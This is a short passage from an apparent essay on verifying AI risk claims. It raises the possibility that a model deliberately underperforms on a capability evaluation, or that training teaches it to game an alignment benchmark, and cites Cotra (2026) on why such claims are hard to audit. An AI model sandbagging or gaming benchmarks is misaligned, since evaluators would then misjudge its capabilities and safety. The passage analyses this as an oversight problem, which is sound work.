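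The remaining doubts are the most serious, and proofs do little to resolve them. A proof of inference could show that the committed model gave the weak answers that persuaded METR its abilities were limited, but not that the model was trying. No one can prove that a model is free of misalignment without first defining misalignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. She adds that even a good score on an alignment benchmark is hard to interpret, since training may have taught the model to game the benchmark.
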